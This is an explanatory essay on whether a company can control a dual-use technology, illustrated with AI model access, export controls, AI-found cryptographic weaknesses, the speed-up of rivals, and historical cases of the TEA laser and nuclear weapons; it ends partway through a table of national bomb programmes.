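# Can a company keep control of a dual-use technology it has developed?

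## What a company controls when it controls a technology

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not put it on general sale. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page about the access scheme, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organisations with access. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access without authorisation on the day the model was announced.

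Mythos Preview is a dual-use technology, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones. The ability to find a software flaw helps both programmers who want to fix it and intruders who want to exploit it. A company that develops such a technology may want to choose who can buy it or what they can use it for. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on what it is trying to control and what it counts as control.

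Legal definitions of "dual-use" differ, and most are narrower than the everyday one. The European Union's export rules define dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, including software and technology, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database. Examples are nuclear materials, lasers and marine equipment. *Double-edged tech*, a briefing from the European think tank CFG, takes a similar definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. It contrasts this with a US rule on pathogen research that covers any work that could affect public health, crops, animals or the environment. AI fits awkwardly into these definitions. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, applied the term to general-purpose AI models, but the EU's AI Act does not. Shevlane pointed out in *Structured Access* (2022) that AI is dual-use in two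 ways, because people can use a system directly for harm and can also modify one that its makers designed only for good purposes.

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text or other data through the function, compare its output with a target, and repeatedly adjust the weights to shrink the difference. The trained weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files and suitable machines can run the model and alter it. Compute is the computing power needed to train, test and run a model. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes data centres with thousands of specialised chips, while answering a single question takes far less compute.

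Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and customers send in questions over the internet and get answers back without holding a copy. Anthropic sells its Claude models this way. The difference matters because, as CFG observes, data, algorithms and finished models pass effortlessly between people, while chips are physical and easier to trace.

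### Four things to hold

The obvious thing to guard is the artefact itself, which may be a machine or a file of weights. To copy a machine, someone has to build another one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the effects of keeping AI weights from the public, contrasts weights with the cheap drones used in the war in Ukraine, which need production, logistics, operators and maintenance. Weights can spread without any of these. One person's copy takes nothing away from another's, and copies can go anywhere in the world and are hard to recall. An owner can repossess a machine or stop supplying spare parts, but can do neither with a file on someone else's computer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that anyone who has a dangerous model's weights can remove its safeguards and improve its harmful abilities without the developer's oversight, and that nobody can reverse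 a public release.

The recipe for an artefact consists of the designs, code, data and methods used to make it. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) calls dangerous information of this kind a "data hazard" and gives the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon as an example. A recipe can be copied as easily as a file of model weights, but the recipient still needs the materials, equipment or compute to carry it out. It stays useful for longer than the weights, because a thief can also use it to get a start on next year's model. A recipe also includes records of what did not work. The *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that such a record can be a valuable secret, because a competitor who reads it can avoid the same dead ends.

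A company can sometimes regain partial control of a trade secret that was wrongfully taken. Courts may order whoever took it to stop using it and to return or destroy the documents. But legal protection ends if the secret has become common knowledge in the trade. WIPO reports that some countries also let a recipient who got the information in good faith keep using it, even after learning where it came from.

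Much of what a skilled team can do depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down and that they pass on mainly by working together. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of how AI knowledge moves between firms, cites Netflix engineers who attribute success with AI partly to a deep familiarity with how people use that platform, built up through continuous experiment. Even a technically strong AI worker may struggle to apply such knowledge at a new employer. Tacit knowledge is therefore slow to copy, and a rival who wants it probably has to hire the people who have it. The original company can't take it back from them. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, states that the personal skills and talents an employee develops at work are not trade secrets, though facts the employee has memorised may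 be.

The least tangible part of a technology is the existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done. Bostrom argues that a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, may be enough guidance for a well-prepared developer, and that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb raises the chance that someone else will succeed in building one. An existence proof spreads as news does, and nobody can retract it. Companies often disclose it deliberately. Anthropic's announcement stated that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the makers of the software), and the company probably could not have brought in some 50 organisations without telling them something similar. Bostrom also sees a risk in secrecy, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is worth pursuing.

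### Three meanings of control

A company can control a technology by keeping others from obtaining it, by limiting what they do with it once they have it, or by retaining the power to withdraw it later. It can have one of these kinds of control without the others. For example, a company that sells a machine outright to anyone who can pay may still restrict its use in the sales contract. If a company publishes the weights of an AI model, it permanently loses the ability to keep others from obtaining the model or to withdraw it.

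The developer of Mythos Preview tried to exclude outsiders, but in at least one instance this failed within a day. The outsiders reportedly had only access, which a developer can cut off. A stolen copy of the weights would have been a much worse loss.

Shevlane proposed the term structured access for a way of governing use in which the developer lets people use a system through an interface it controls, without handing over the system. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Some limits may be in the software, such as a model that refuses certain requests. Others are procedural, such as vetting customers and turning away those with the wrong purpose. Both kinds do little if the customer can alter the system or rebuild it without them, so the developer also needs to control modification and reproduction. The idea also applies outside AI. Laboratories that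 make DNA to order can screen each order for sequences that would help in building a biological weapon, and the customer gets the DNA but not the synthesis machine.

Publishing only part of a technology is a poor way to control its use. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot developed by Microsoft researchers. They worried about its offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate no text without that code, but if they found a replacement online, they had the complete chatbot. Shevlane argues that no amount of how-to information would let people achieve only the good ends.

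Anthropic applied use controls to its next release. On 9 June 2026, the company put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It offered Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Three days later, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government order barred every foreign national from using them, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic disagreed with the order and said that complying meant switching off the models for all customers. It could do so because the weights were on servers it could access. An open-weight model has no comparable switch. The withdrawal prevented only future use,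 and customers kept whatever code and text the models had already given them.

### Copying, independent discovery and the lead

Secrecy can protect a technology from being copied, but it can't stop a rival from developing the same thing independently, and trade secret law doesn't prohibit this either. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) lists theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy among the improper means of acquiring a secret, and expressly excludes independent derivation. The independent developer may even end up in the stronger position, since according to WIPO's *Trade Secrets*, someone who independently develops a process that another firm has kept secret can patent it.

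Reverse engineering, taking a product apart to learn how it works, is hard to classify as either copying or independent development. It is copying in any ordinary sense, yet trade secret law generally permits it, though in some countries a purchase contract may forbid it. Independence also comes in degrees. A team that starts work because it has heard of a rival's success has copied no design, but it has still benefited from that success. The distinction matters to the company because better security might stop a thief but would not slow that team.

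All these cases can be measured by the company's lead over another party, which is the time between the company having a capability and that party having it. The same interval is the other party's lag. A company has a separate lead over each party for each capability. Tech Brew (2026) dates both the Mythos announcement and the outsiders' access to 7 April, so their lag was zero counted from the announcement. It was longer by the stricter measure, which counts from the day Anthropic first had the model working. The general public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class, but that model came with safeguards against hacking, so the public's lag on hacking capability had not ended.

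How long a company's lead lasts also depends on the resources of those trying to catch up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses the term "capability moat" for the gap between what a privileged actor and a poorly resourced one can do. It argues that restricting a technology keeps this gap wide when privileged actors have substitutes for it and others have none. A restriction may therefore delay small groups for a long time but a rival laboratory hardly at all.

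### Legal tools and export controls

Trade secret law covers information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. According to WIPO, what counts as reasonable depends on the size of the company, the value of the information and the risk of theft; passwords, confidentiality clauses and need-to-know access often suffice. Protection requires no registration and has no time limit. It is hard to enforce, however, because the holder has to prove that the information qualified as a secret and that the defendant took it wrongfully, and a defendant usually uses a stolen secret in private.

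A patent gives a company an exclusive right to an invention in exchange for disclosing how it works. The right generally lasts 20 years from filing, applies only in the countries that grant it, and holds even against people who develop the same invention independently. According to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to replicate it, and many countries publish applications 18 months after filing. This may suit a firm worried about a competitor's sales, but it suits a dual-use developer badly, because the people the developer most wants to stop, a hostile army or a criminal gang, can read the patent and have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

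Companies supplement both with contracts. A confidentiality agreement forbids staff, suppliers or partners to disclose what they learn. While it lasts, a non-compete agreement keeps a former employee from working for a competitor, and so keeps the employee's tacit knowledge from that competitor too. Many jurisdictions prohibit non-competes in principle or enforce them only under certain conditions, because people have an interest in choosing their work freely.

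Unlike companies, states can impose export controls, which require a licence before certain goods or knowledge go abroad. Under the EU's rules, as EUR-Lex sets out, a researcher can be an exporter, and sending a dual-use item electronically or carrying it in person counts as exporting it. In the United States the Commerce Department administers dual-use controls, mainly under a 2018 law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, a power it has used fairly regularly on sales of semiconductors to China. In Just Security's reading, this power was most likely the basis of the June order to Anthropic, but the order's breadth had no precedent. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026),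 the order was new because it applied laws about transferring sensitive technology to merely using a model. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days in which Anthropic could not decide who used the two models.

### Three views

People disagree about how much a developer can achieve by controlling a dual-use technology. One view is that building a capability speeds up its development elsewhere, because the first success shows others where to put their effort and knowledge of the method then leaks out. A more hopeful view is that copying stays slow even when secrets escape, because a follower also needs know-how and scarce inputs that a document or file can't supply. A third view is that control works for a limited time, and that its value depends on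 what the company and everyone else do during that time.

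## The view that building a capability speeds it up for others

A company can keep its designs secret and still help others build the same thing, because others learn from its success that the work is worth doing. People who hold this view count that as a loss of control. They worry about acceleration, meaning how much earlier others get a capability because the first developer built it.

### How one success leads to another

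Before anyone has succeeded, a research director must decide whether to fund something that may be impossible. Suppose a project would cost $100 million and bring in $300 million if it worked. At a 20% chance of success, the expected return is $60 million, so the director turns it down. Once a competitor succeeds, the chance may look more like 80%. The expected return is now $240 million, and the project goes ahead even though nobody at the director's firm has learned any technical details.

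Building a capability shows others that it is possible, and Bostrom calls the risk this creates an "idea hazard". *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes "four minute mile" effects: after one lab makes a breakthrough, the others realise that they can do it too and put a lot of effort into reimplementing it. (Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and another runner beat his record 46 days later.) The essay's examples are AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the first "reasoning" models, both of which had imitators within months. These examples suggest that a breakthrough speeds up other labs, but they don't establish when the imitators would have succeeded without one to follow.

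A success also shows people where to look. Say that ten approaches seem plausible, each takes four months to test, and only one works. A team that tries them in random order will need five and a half attempts on average, or 22 months. If the first developer's announcement narrows the options to two, the average falls to one and a half attempts, or six months. Bostrom calls this an "attention hazard", and it applies even to ideas that are already public. An adversary has a vast number of options to search through, and anyone who points to the best ones shortens the search. Defenders can do this by accident. A loud public debate about protecting a country from engineered viruses may lead its enemies to think that viruses are more promising weapons than explosives.

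AI researchers have usually given others much more than a hint. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, Shevlane reports that researchers treat their code roughly as a biologist treats a lab notebook, and share it so that others can repeat the experiment. They share the trained model too, since a written description is no substitute for it. Their careers depend on publishing, because employers ask applicants for papers at the leading conferences and some firms consider publications when deciding on promotions. Once a paper is out, the researchers can ask for a citation but can't stop anyone from using the idea. Shevlane writes that AI systems therefore spread with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them first as scientific findings and only later as hazardous machines. Since the interviews, which took place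 between 2019 and 2021, the leading companies have come to publish far less about their best models, but they still hire from a field that rewards openness.

Competitors can copy an organisation's ways of working as well as its technology. Bostrom's term "template hazard" covers ways of working that others pick up by watching. One of Epoch AI's examples fits this description, because one company's decision to release a model openly also made other companies' models more available. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights, several other Chinese labs did the same with theirs, and Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

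On this view, a success also draws investors and ambitious researchers into the field, and the people who worked on it become valuable to everyone else. Bostrom lists both headhunting and reverse engineering as ways for a firm to get a competitor's knowledge. According to Epoch AI, researchers often move from companies with a lot of compute to companies with less, for instance from OpenAI to Mistral in France, though many move the other way.

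Finally, competitors who see they have fallen behind may hurry. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how companies and governments cite each other's progress as a reason to drop safety rules. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri thinks this race is self-defeating, because AI capabilities spread so fast that adversaries get the same dangerous tools within months. The main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

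This figure shows that a lead in test scores can shrink quickly, but it only partly supports this view, because Chinese companies might have improved just as fast without an American example to follow. Epoch AI's author, who uses a broader index of test results, guesses that the gap between the two countries has not changed much.

### Developers who held back

If discovery itself speeds others up, one response is to make fewer discoveries, which Bostrom lists among the options. Another, which some AI organisations have tried, is to continue making discoveries but keep them secret.

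The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal unless its staff explicitly decided to publish them. They would usually do so because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained that research meant to make AI safer might also help people build powerful AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to feel free to explore ideas that might be unsafe to publish.

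Conjecture, an AI company in London, published an internal policy on information hazards in 2022. The policy classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only a defined group may know about a private one. The company wanted to avoid speeding up the arrival of AI systems that it believed could cause human extinction.

We can't learn much from either policy about whether holding back works. MIRI's policy could have delayed somebody only if its unpublished ideas were good, and outsiders can't tell whether they were. Secrecy of this kind also deprives the researchers of the criticism they would have got by publishing.

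In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and it began to release Claude only when the gap with the best public models had narrowed. The company accepted the acceleration argument and chose its release date partly to limit the effect.

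Anthropic's models have since become some of the most capable in the field, and critics fault the company for this. *The Compendium* (2024), by Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy and colleagues, counts Anthropic among the main drivers of the race to build human-level AI, together with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The history of these companies gives the criticism some support. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to control the technology. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI, many of them worried about safety, founded Anthropic. Each attempt to develop AI more responsibly added another well-funded competitor.

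### Lead and acceleration

Some of this dispute comes from confusing a company's lead with acceleration. Acceleration is how much sooner a rival succeeds than it would have if the company had never built the capability.

Suppose a rival working alone would succeed in month 24. The developer succeeds in month 12, and the rival learns of this and succeeds in month 17. The developer's lead is five months, and its success has sped up the rival by seven. If the rival had learned nothing, the lead would have been 12 months, so each month lost from the lead is a month by which the rival succeeds sooner.

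Let *D* be the month the developer succeeds, *R* the month the rival would have succeeded alone, and *L* the number of months the rival needs to follow. The rival gets the capability in month *D + L* or month *R*, whichever comes first. The developer therefore speeds up the rival by *R − D − L* months, or by zero if that number is negative.

Now suppose the rival would have built the capability in month 13 anyway. The head start is then only one month, so the rival can gain at most one month, and only if it can copy at once. If copying would take five months, the rival would do better to finish its own work, and the acceleration is zero.

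The effect also depends on when the rival finds out. If the developer succeeds in month 12 but hides this until month 20, a rival that needs five months to copy the technology would finish in month 25. The rival would have succeeded on its own by month 24, so the developer hasn't sped it up and keeps a lead of a full year. To do this, the company must go eight months without selling its invention or letting anything leak.

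| Situation | Rival alone | Rival in fact | Lead | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival follows five months after the success | Month 24 | Month 17 | 5 months | 7 months |
| Rival was nearly there and needs five months to copy | Month 13 | Month 13 | 1 month | None |
| Rival was nearly there and copies at once | Month 13 | Month 12 | None | 1 month |
| Developer hides its success until month 20 | Month 24 | Month 24 | 12 months | None |

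A company can be well ahead of everyone else and still cause the public to get the technology sooner. If the rival in the first row gives its version away ten months after finishing it, the public gets the technology in month 27. Without the company, the public would have had to wait until month 34. The company can correctly say that it was 15 months ahead of the public, but its critics are also right that the public got the technology seven months early.

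The effect can grow if the company keeps developing the technology. Bostrom argues, in the case of weapons, that leakage may depend on the size of the gap between two countries, and that the leader may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond what its enemy has. The leader might expect more research to keep it at least a few steps ahead even if each discovery eventually leaks, but under this limit faster invention would leave its lead unchanged and move both sides more quickly towards more destructive weapons.

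Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build each generation of a technology, and a rival working alone would take 24. If the rival follows the developer by five months each time, it gets the first generation in month 17 instead of month 24, the second in month 29 instead of month 48, and the third in month 41 instead of month 72. The developer's lead stays at five months while the rival's acceleration grows from seven months to 19 and then to 31, so a company that tracked only its lead would not notice the acceleration.

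Bostrom adds that some technologies, possibly including the hydrogen bomb, reach a point where there is little left to improve. The leader then runs out of discoveries and everyone else catches up. A leading country might want to advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead. This is harder for a company, since its customers and investors will compare it with competitors who may not be slowing down.

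Acceleration also differs between parties. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that when researchers publish something that people could misuse, the actors who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. In the terms used above, a top laboratory gains little because its *R* is early, and a small criminal gang gains little because its *L* is enormous. A mid-sized state with good engineers may gain years. The paper warns that the zone can move, because even a publication without code or tools often leads others to produce them, which lets less capable people use the result.

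### "Someone else would have built it"

Developers usually reply to this argument that the capability was coming anyway. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the company's position as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Researchers use the same reply on a smaller scale. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that people could study the threat, and published the code. Shevlane and Dafoe report that part of the justification was that malicious actors could easily build their own.

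Sometimes the reply is right. In the second row of the table, the developer changed almost nothing, and that may be the normal case in a crowded field. Anthropic's version of the reply also claims that it matters who gets there first. Someone could accept a month of acceleration in order to have a more careful company in the lead.

The claim that someone else would have built the capability is incomplete without a date. It is true whether a rival would have succeeded in month 13 or month 60, but in the second case the developer may have brought the capability forward by years.

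The reply also gives strange results when several companies use it at once. Suppose three companies are due to succeed in months 12, 13 and 14, and a hostile government can follow five months after the first success. On its own, the government would need until month 36. With all three companies working, it gets the capability in month 17, or in month 18 if the first company drops out. If only the second or only the third drops out, nothing changes. So each company can truthfully claim that leaving would delay the government by a month at most, even though the delay would be 19 months if all three left.

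Shevlane and Dafoe saw this problem in decisions about publishing research. They think researchers should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for a profession settling its norms, but it is less obviously right for a single firm that has no power over the others. By leaving, that firm will get one month instead of the 19, and it will lose whatever influence it had. The calculation changes if the companies can agree to stop together or if a government can stop them all, and a firm that relies on the reply ought at least to support such an agreement.

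The rival's date may also depend on the developer. Perhaps the second company is due in month 13 only because it has spent two years chasing the first. If the first company had never started, the second might have been due in month 30. If so, a developer that treats its rivals' current speed as fixed is justifying its own speed by a race it helped to create.

A reply that was true when a project began can also stop being true later. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom considers this fear reasonable given what they knew, although it turned out to be unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later judged the original decision to join morally justified, but thought it was a moral failure not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb. By then,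 the American project was the one others would follow, and Soviet spies were already copying from it.

### What multiple discovery can tell us

The best general evidence for the reply comes from the history of science, where two or more people have often made the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that this is the normal pattern and that discoveries made by only one person need explaining. Merton and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Merton also suspected that many apparent single discoveries would have been multiples if other scientists had finished their work, since those who learn that someone has beaten them to a result tend to drop the work and leave no record of it.

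If Merton is right, removing any one developer from history would usually make little difference. Critics have raised several doubts about this.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance could produce much the same pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 184 apples will have two hands on them and about 61 will have three, which is close to Merton's counts. Each person has about a 63% chance of grabbing an apple that somebody else is also holding. So the reply would hold for most discoveries and fail for more than a third of them, even though no particular discovery was inevitable. The 63% figure does not carry over to real technologies, because researchers can see which discoveries are within reach and crowd around them. But the model shows that a long list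 of multiples is compatible with many discoveries having depended on one person.

The time between discoveries matters more for this question. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton pointed out that only about a fifth of Merton's multiples fell within a single year, while about a third spanned a decade or more. A discovery that two people made twelve years apart counts as a multiple in Merton's sense, but the first discoverer could have brought it forward by up to twelve years.

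People credited with the same discovery may not have found the same thing. Two years before Merton's paper, the historian Thomas Kuhn examined a famous example, the conservation of energy, which historians credit to about a dozen people between 1830 and 1850. Kuhn found that they had said quite different things, which came to look like one discovery only afterwards.

Multiple discovery is decent evidence that others would often have made the same discovery, but it is poor evidence of how soon, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to build something dangerous.

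### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case seems at first to strongly support the reply. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there for anyone to find. The companies added that the flaws do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

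The two companies defended the work with a form of the "someone else would" reply. They pointed out that there are research labs outside the United States, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A day earlier, Goldwasser (2026) had argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing cryptography makes it stronger.

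VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and another federal body of much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. In asking for a pause, the government acted on the view that building a capability speeds it up for others, since China could not steal a discovery that nobody had made.

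There are good reasons to treat two labs reaching a capability at nearly the same time as only weak evidence that they worked independently, even though it looks like a textbook case of simultaneous discovery.

Kuhn's objection applies here too. The companies named no algorithms and did not say that they had found the same weaknesses. They may have found different flaws in different systems, in which case the only coincidence is that both had models good enough to find something.

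The labs also have much in common. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between the leading companies. Both labs train large models by similar methods on similar chips, and their staff read the same papers. When two such labs reach a result at about the same time, it may be because their shared methods had become good enough. In that case, the second lab's result is little evidence of what a group without those methods would have done.

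Moreover, each could have known roughly what the other was doing. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, but from that day rival companies knew that a current model could do original work in cryptanalysis, or code-breaking. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) describes rumours, which circulated before the December announcement, that AI companies were withholding discoveries of this kind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells",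 though Zvi thinks that much of the early talk misread him.

The December announcement would be an example of acceleration if OpenAI's researchers started looking after July because of what Anthropic had published, but better evidence for the reply if they had started in the spring. Outsiders can't tell because the companies are withholding their exact discovery timelines.

The case supports a narrow version of the reply. If either company had stopped this work in the summer, the other would probably have found something similar within months, so neither made much difference to the date by itself. The case is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if both had stopped. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If finding these weaknesses takes a frontier model and a lot of computing,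 a lab without either might have needed much longer, and the two American companies may together have created most of the danger that each regards as inevitable. But if next year's ordinary models can find the same weaknesses, the companies have created little danger and given everyone a useful warning.

Each month matters here because the NSA has revealed that adversaries of the United States are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026). Upgrading encryption in 2028 would not protect messages that an adversary recorded in 2026. American and British authorities had aimed to complete the move to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031.

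The announcement probably sped up both attackers and defenders. A capable mathematician in a hostile intelligence service now knows that some widely used cryptography has a mathematical weakness, that an AI model can find it, and that the newer standards are the wrong place to look. This makes the announcement both an idea hazard and an attention hazard. But it also gives defenders a reason to hurry, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to upgrade their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They could hardly have persuaded everyone else to hurry without giving some reason, and they revealed about as little as they could.

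### Measuring acceleration

In all these cases, acceleration is hard to measure because it depends on when the rival would have succeeded alone. Nobody can observe that date, but better records would allow a reasonable estimate.

The most useful evidence on whether one company's success sped up a rival would be the rival's plans from before it heard of that success. A research roadmap that already had a target date, staff and compute assigned is strong evidence that the work was under way. If the rival set up its team the week after the announcement, that suggests the announcement prompted the work. Spending on the relevant experiments before and after the news would show how much effort the news added. Interviews with the engineers could establish whether they had already chosen the method that worked or changed course when they heard about it.

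Discoveries that the first developer kept completely secret can help show how much publicity speeds up rivals. If rivals take 15 months on average to match a secret success and six months to match a public one of similar difficulty, publicity saves them an estimated nine months. Comparable pairs are hard to find, since companies tend to announce the things that were about to become public anyway.

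Analysts could also estimate the speed-up from forecasts. If experts had recorded, before the first success, when they expected each party to reach a capability, an analyst could subtract the actual dates from the forecast ones. A single case would prove little, because such forecasts are often wrong by a year or so. With errors of about 12 months in either direction, it would take roughly a dozen independent cases to distinguish an average acceleration of seven months from luck. The forecasts would also have to assume that the first developer did not exist, and few people have asked forecasters to do that.

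A few dated internal records would settle the first question about the cryptography findings, which is whether OpenAI's work began before or after 28 July.

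## The view that know-how and scarce inputs keep copying slow

A rival who learns that something can be done, or even steals the plans for it, still has to build it. People who are more hopeful about control think this is usually slow because the rival lacks know-how or scarce inputs. They therefore expect *L*, the number of months a rival needs to follow, to be large.

### Skill that instructions leave out

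Some of the best evidence about practical skill comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in 1971 tracked down every British laboratory he could find that had built or was building a TEA laser. This gas laser runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure, which makes it more powerful than earlier kinds. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one early in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

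Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, describes interviews at seven British laboratories and at the five North American laboratories from which they got the technique for building the laser. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was already a considerable literature. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it or exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins traced involved someone moving for a long period. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

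Secrecy explains part of this. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian team admitted that its articles never contained enough for anyone else to repeat the work. But the builders themselves often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, and the wire to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

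Instructions could also overstate the precision needed. One laboratory sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one recipient found impossible. Another British laboratory succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins estimates that the electrode problem took perhaps six months and £2,000 to solve, which is a modest delay. However, these laboratories could visit people who had succeeded, and a company guarding a dangerous technology would not invite them in. In the two years the Canadians kept quiet, nobody else got a gas laser to run above about half an atmosphere. But a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Collins also warns that his example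 probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and few scientists had learned its tricks in training.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies the same idea to a technology that governments guard much more closely. It draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, American designers had programs of up to a million lines of code for simulating explosions, but they did not trust them without an experienced person's judgement. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual explosive power came within 25% of it (version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). A new designer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook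 and given up. Another thought that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also examined attempts by other countries to copy the bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support, but took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British took five years, even though over twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos and afterwards helped to write a manual from memory. They never found a way to stop the explosive charges around the bomb's core from shrinking unevenly in the mould, and had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape.

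| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | Detailed description and diagram from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | Some wartime experience of producing the materials |
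| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | Soviet training, and shredded but legible papers |

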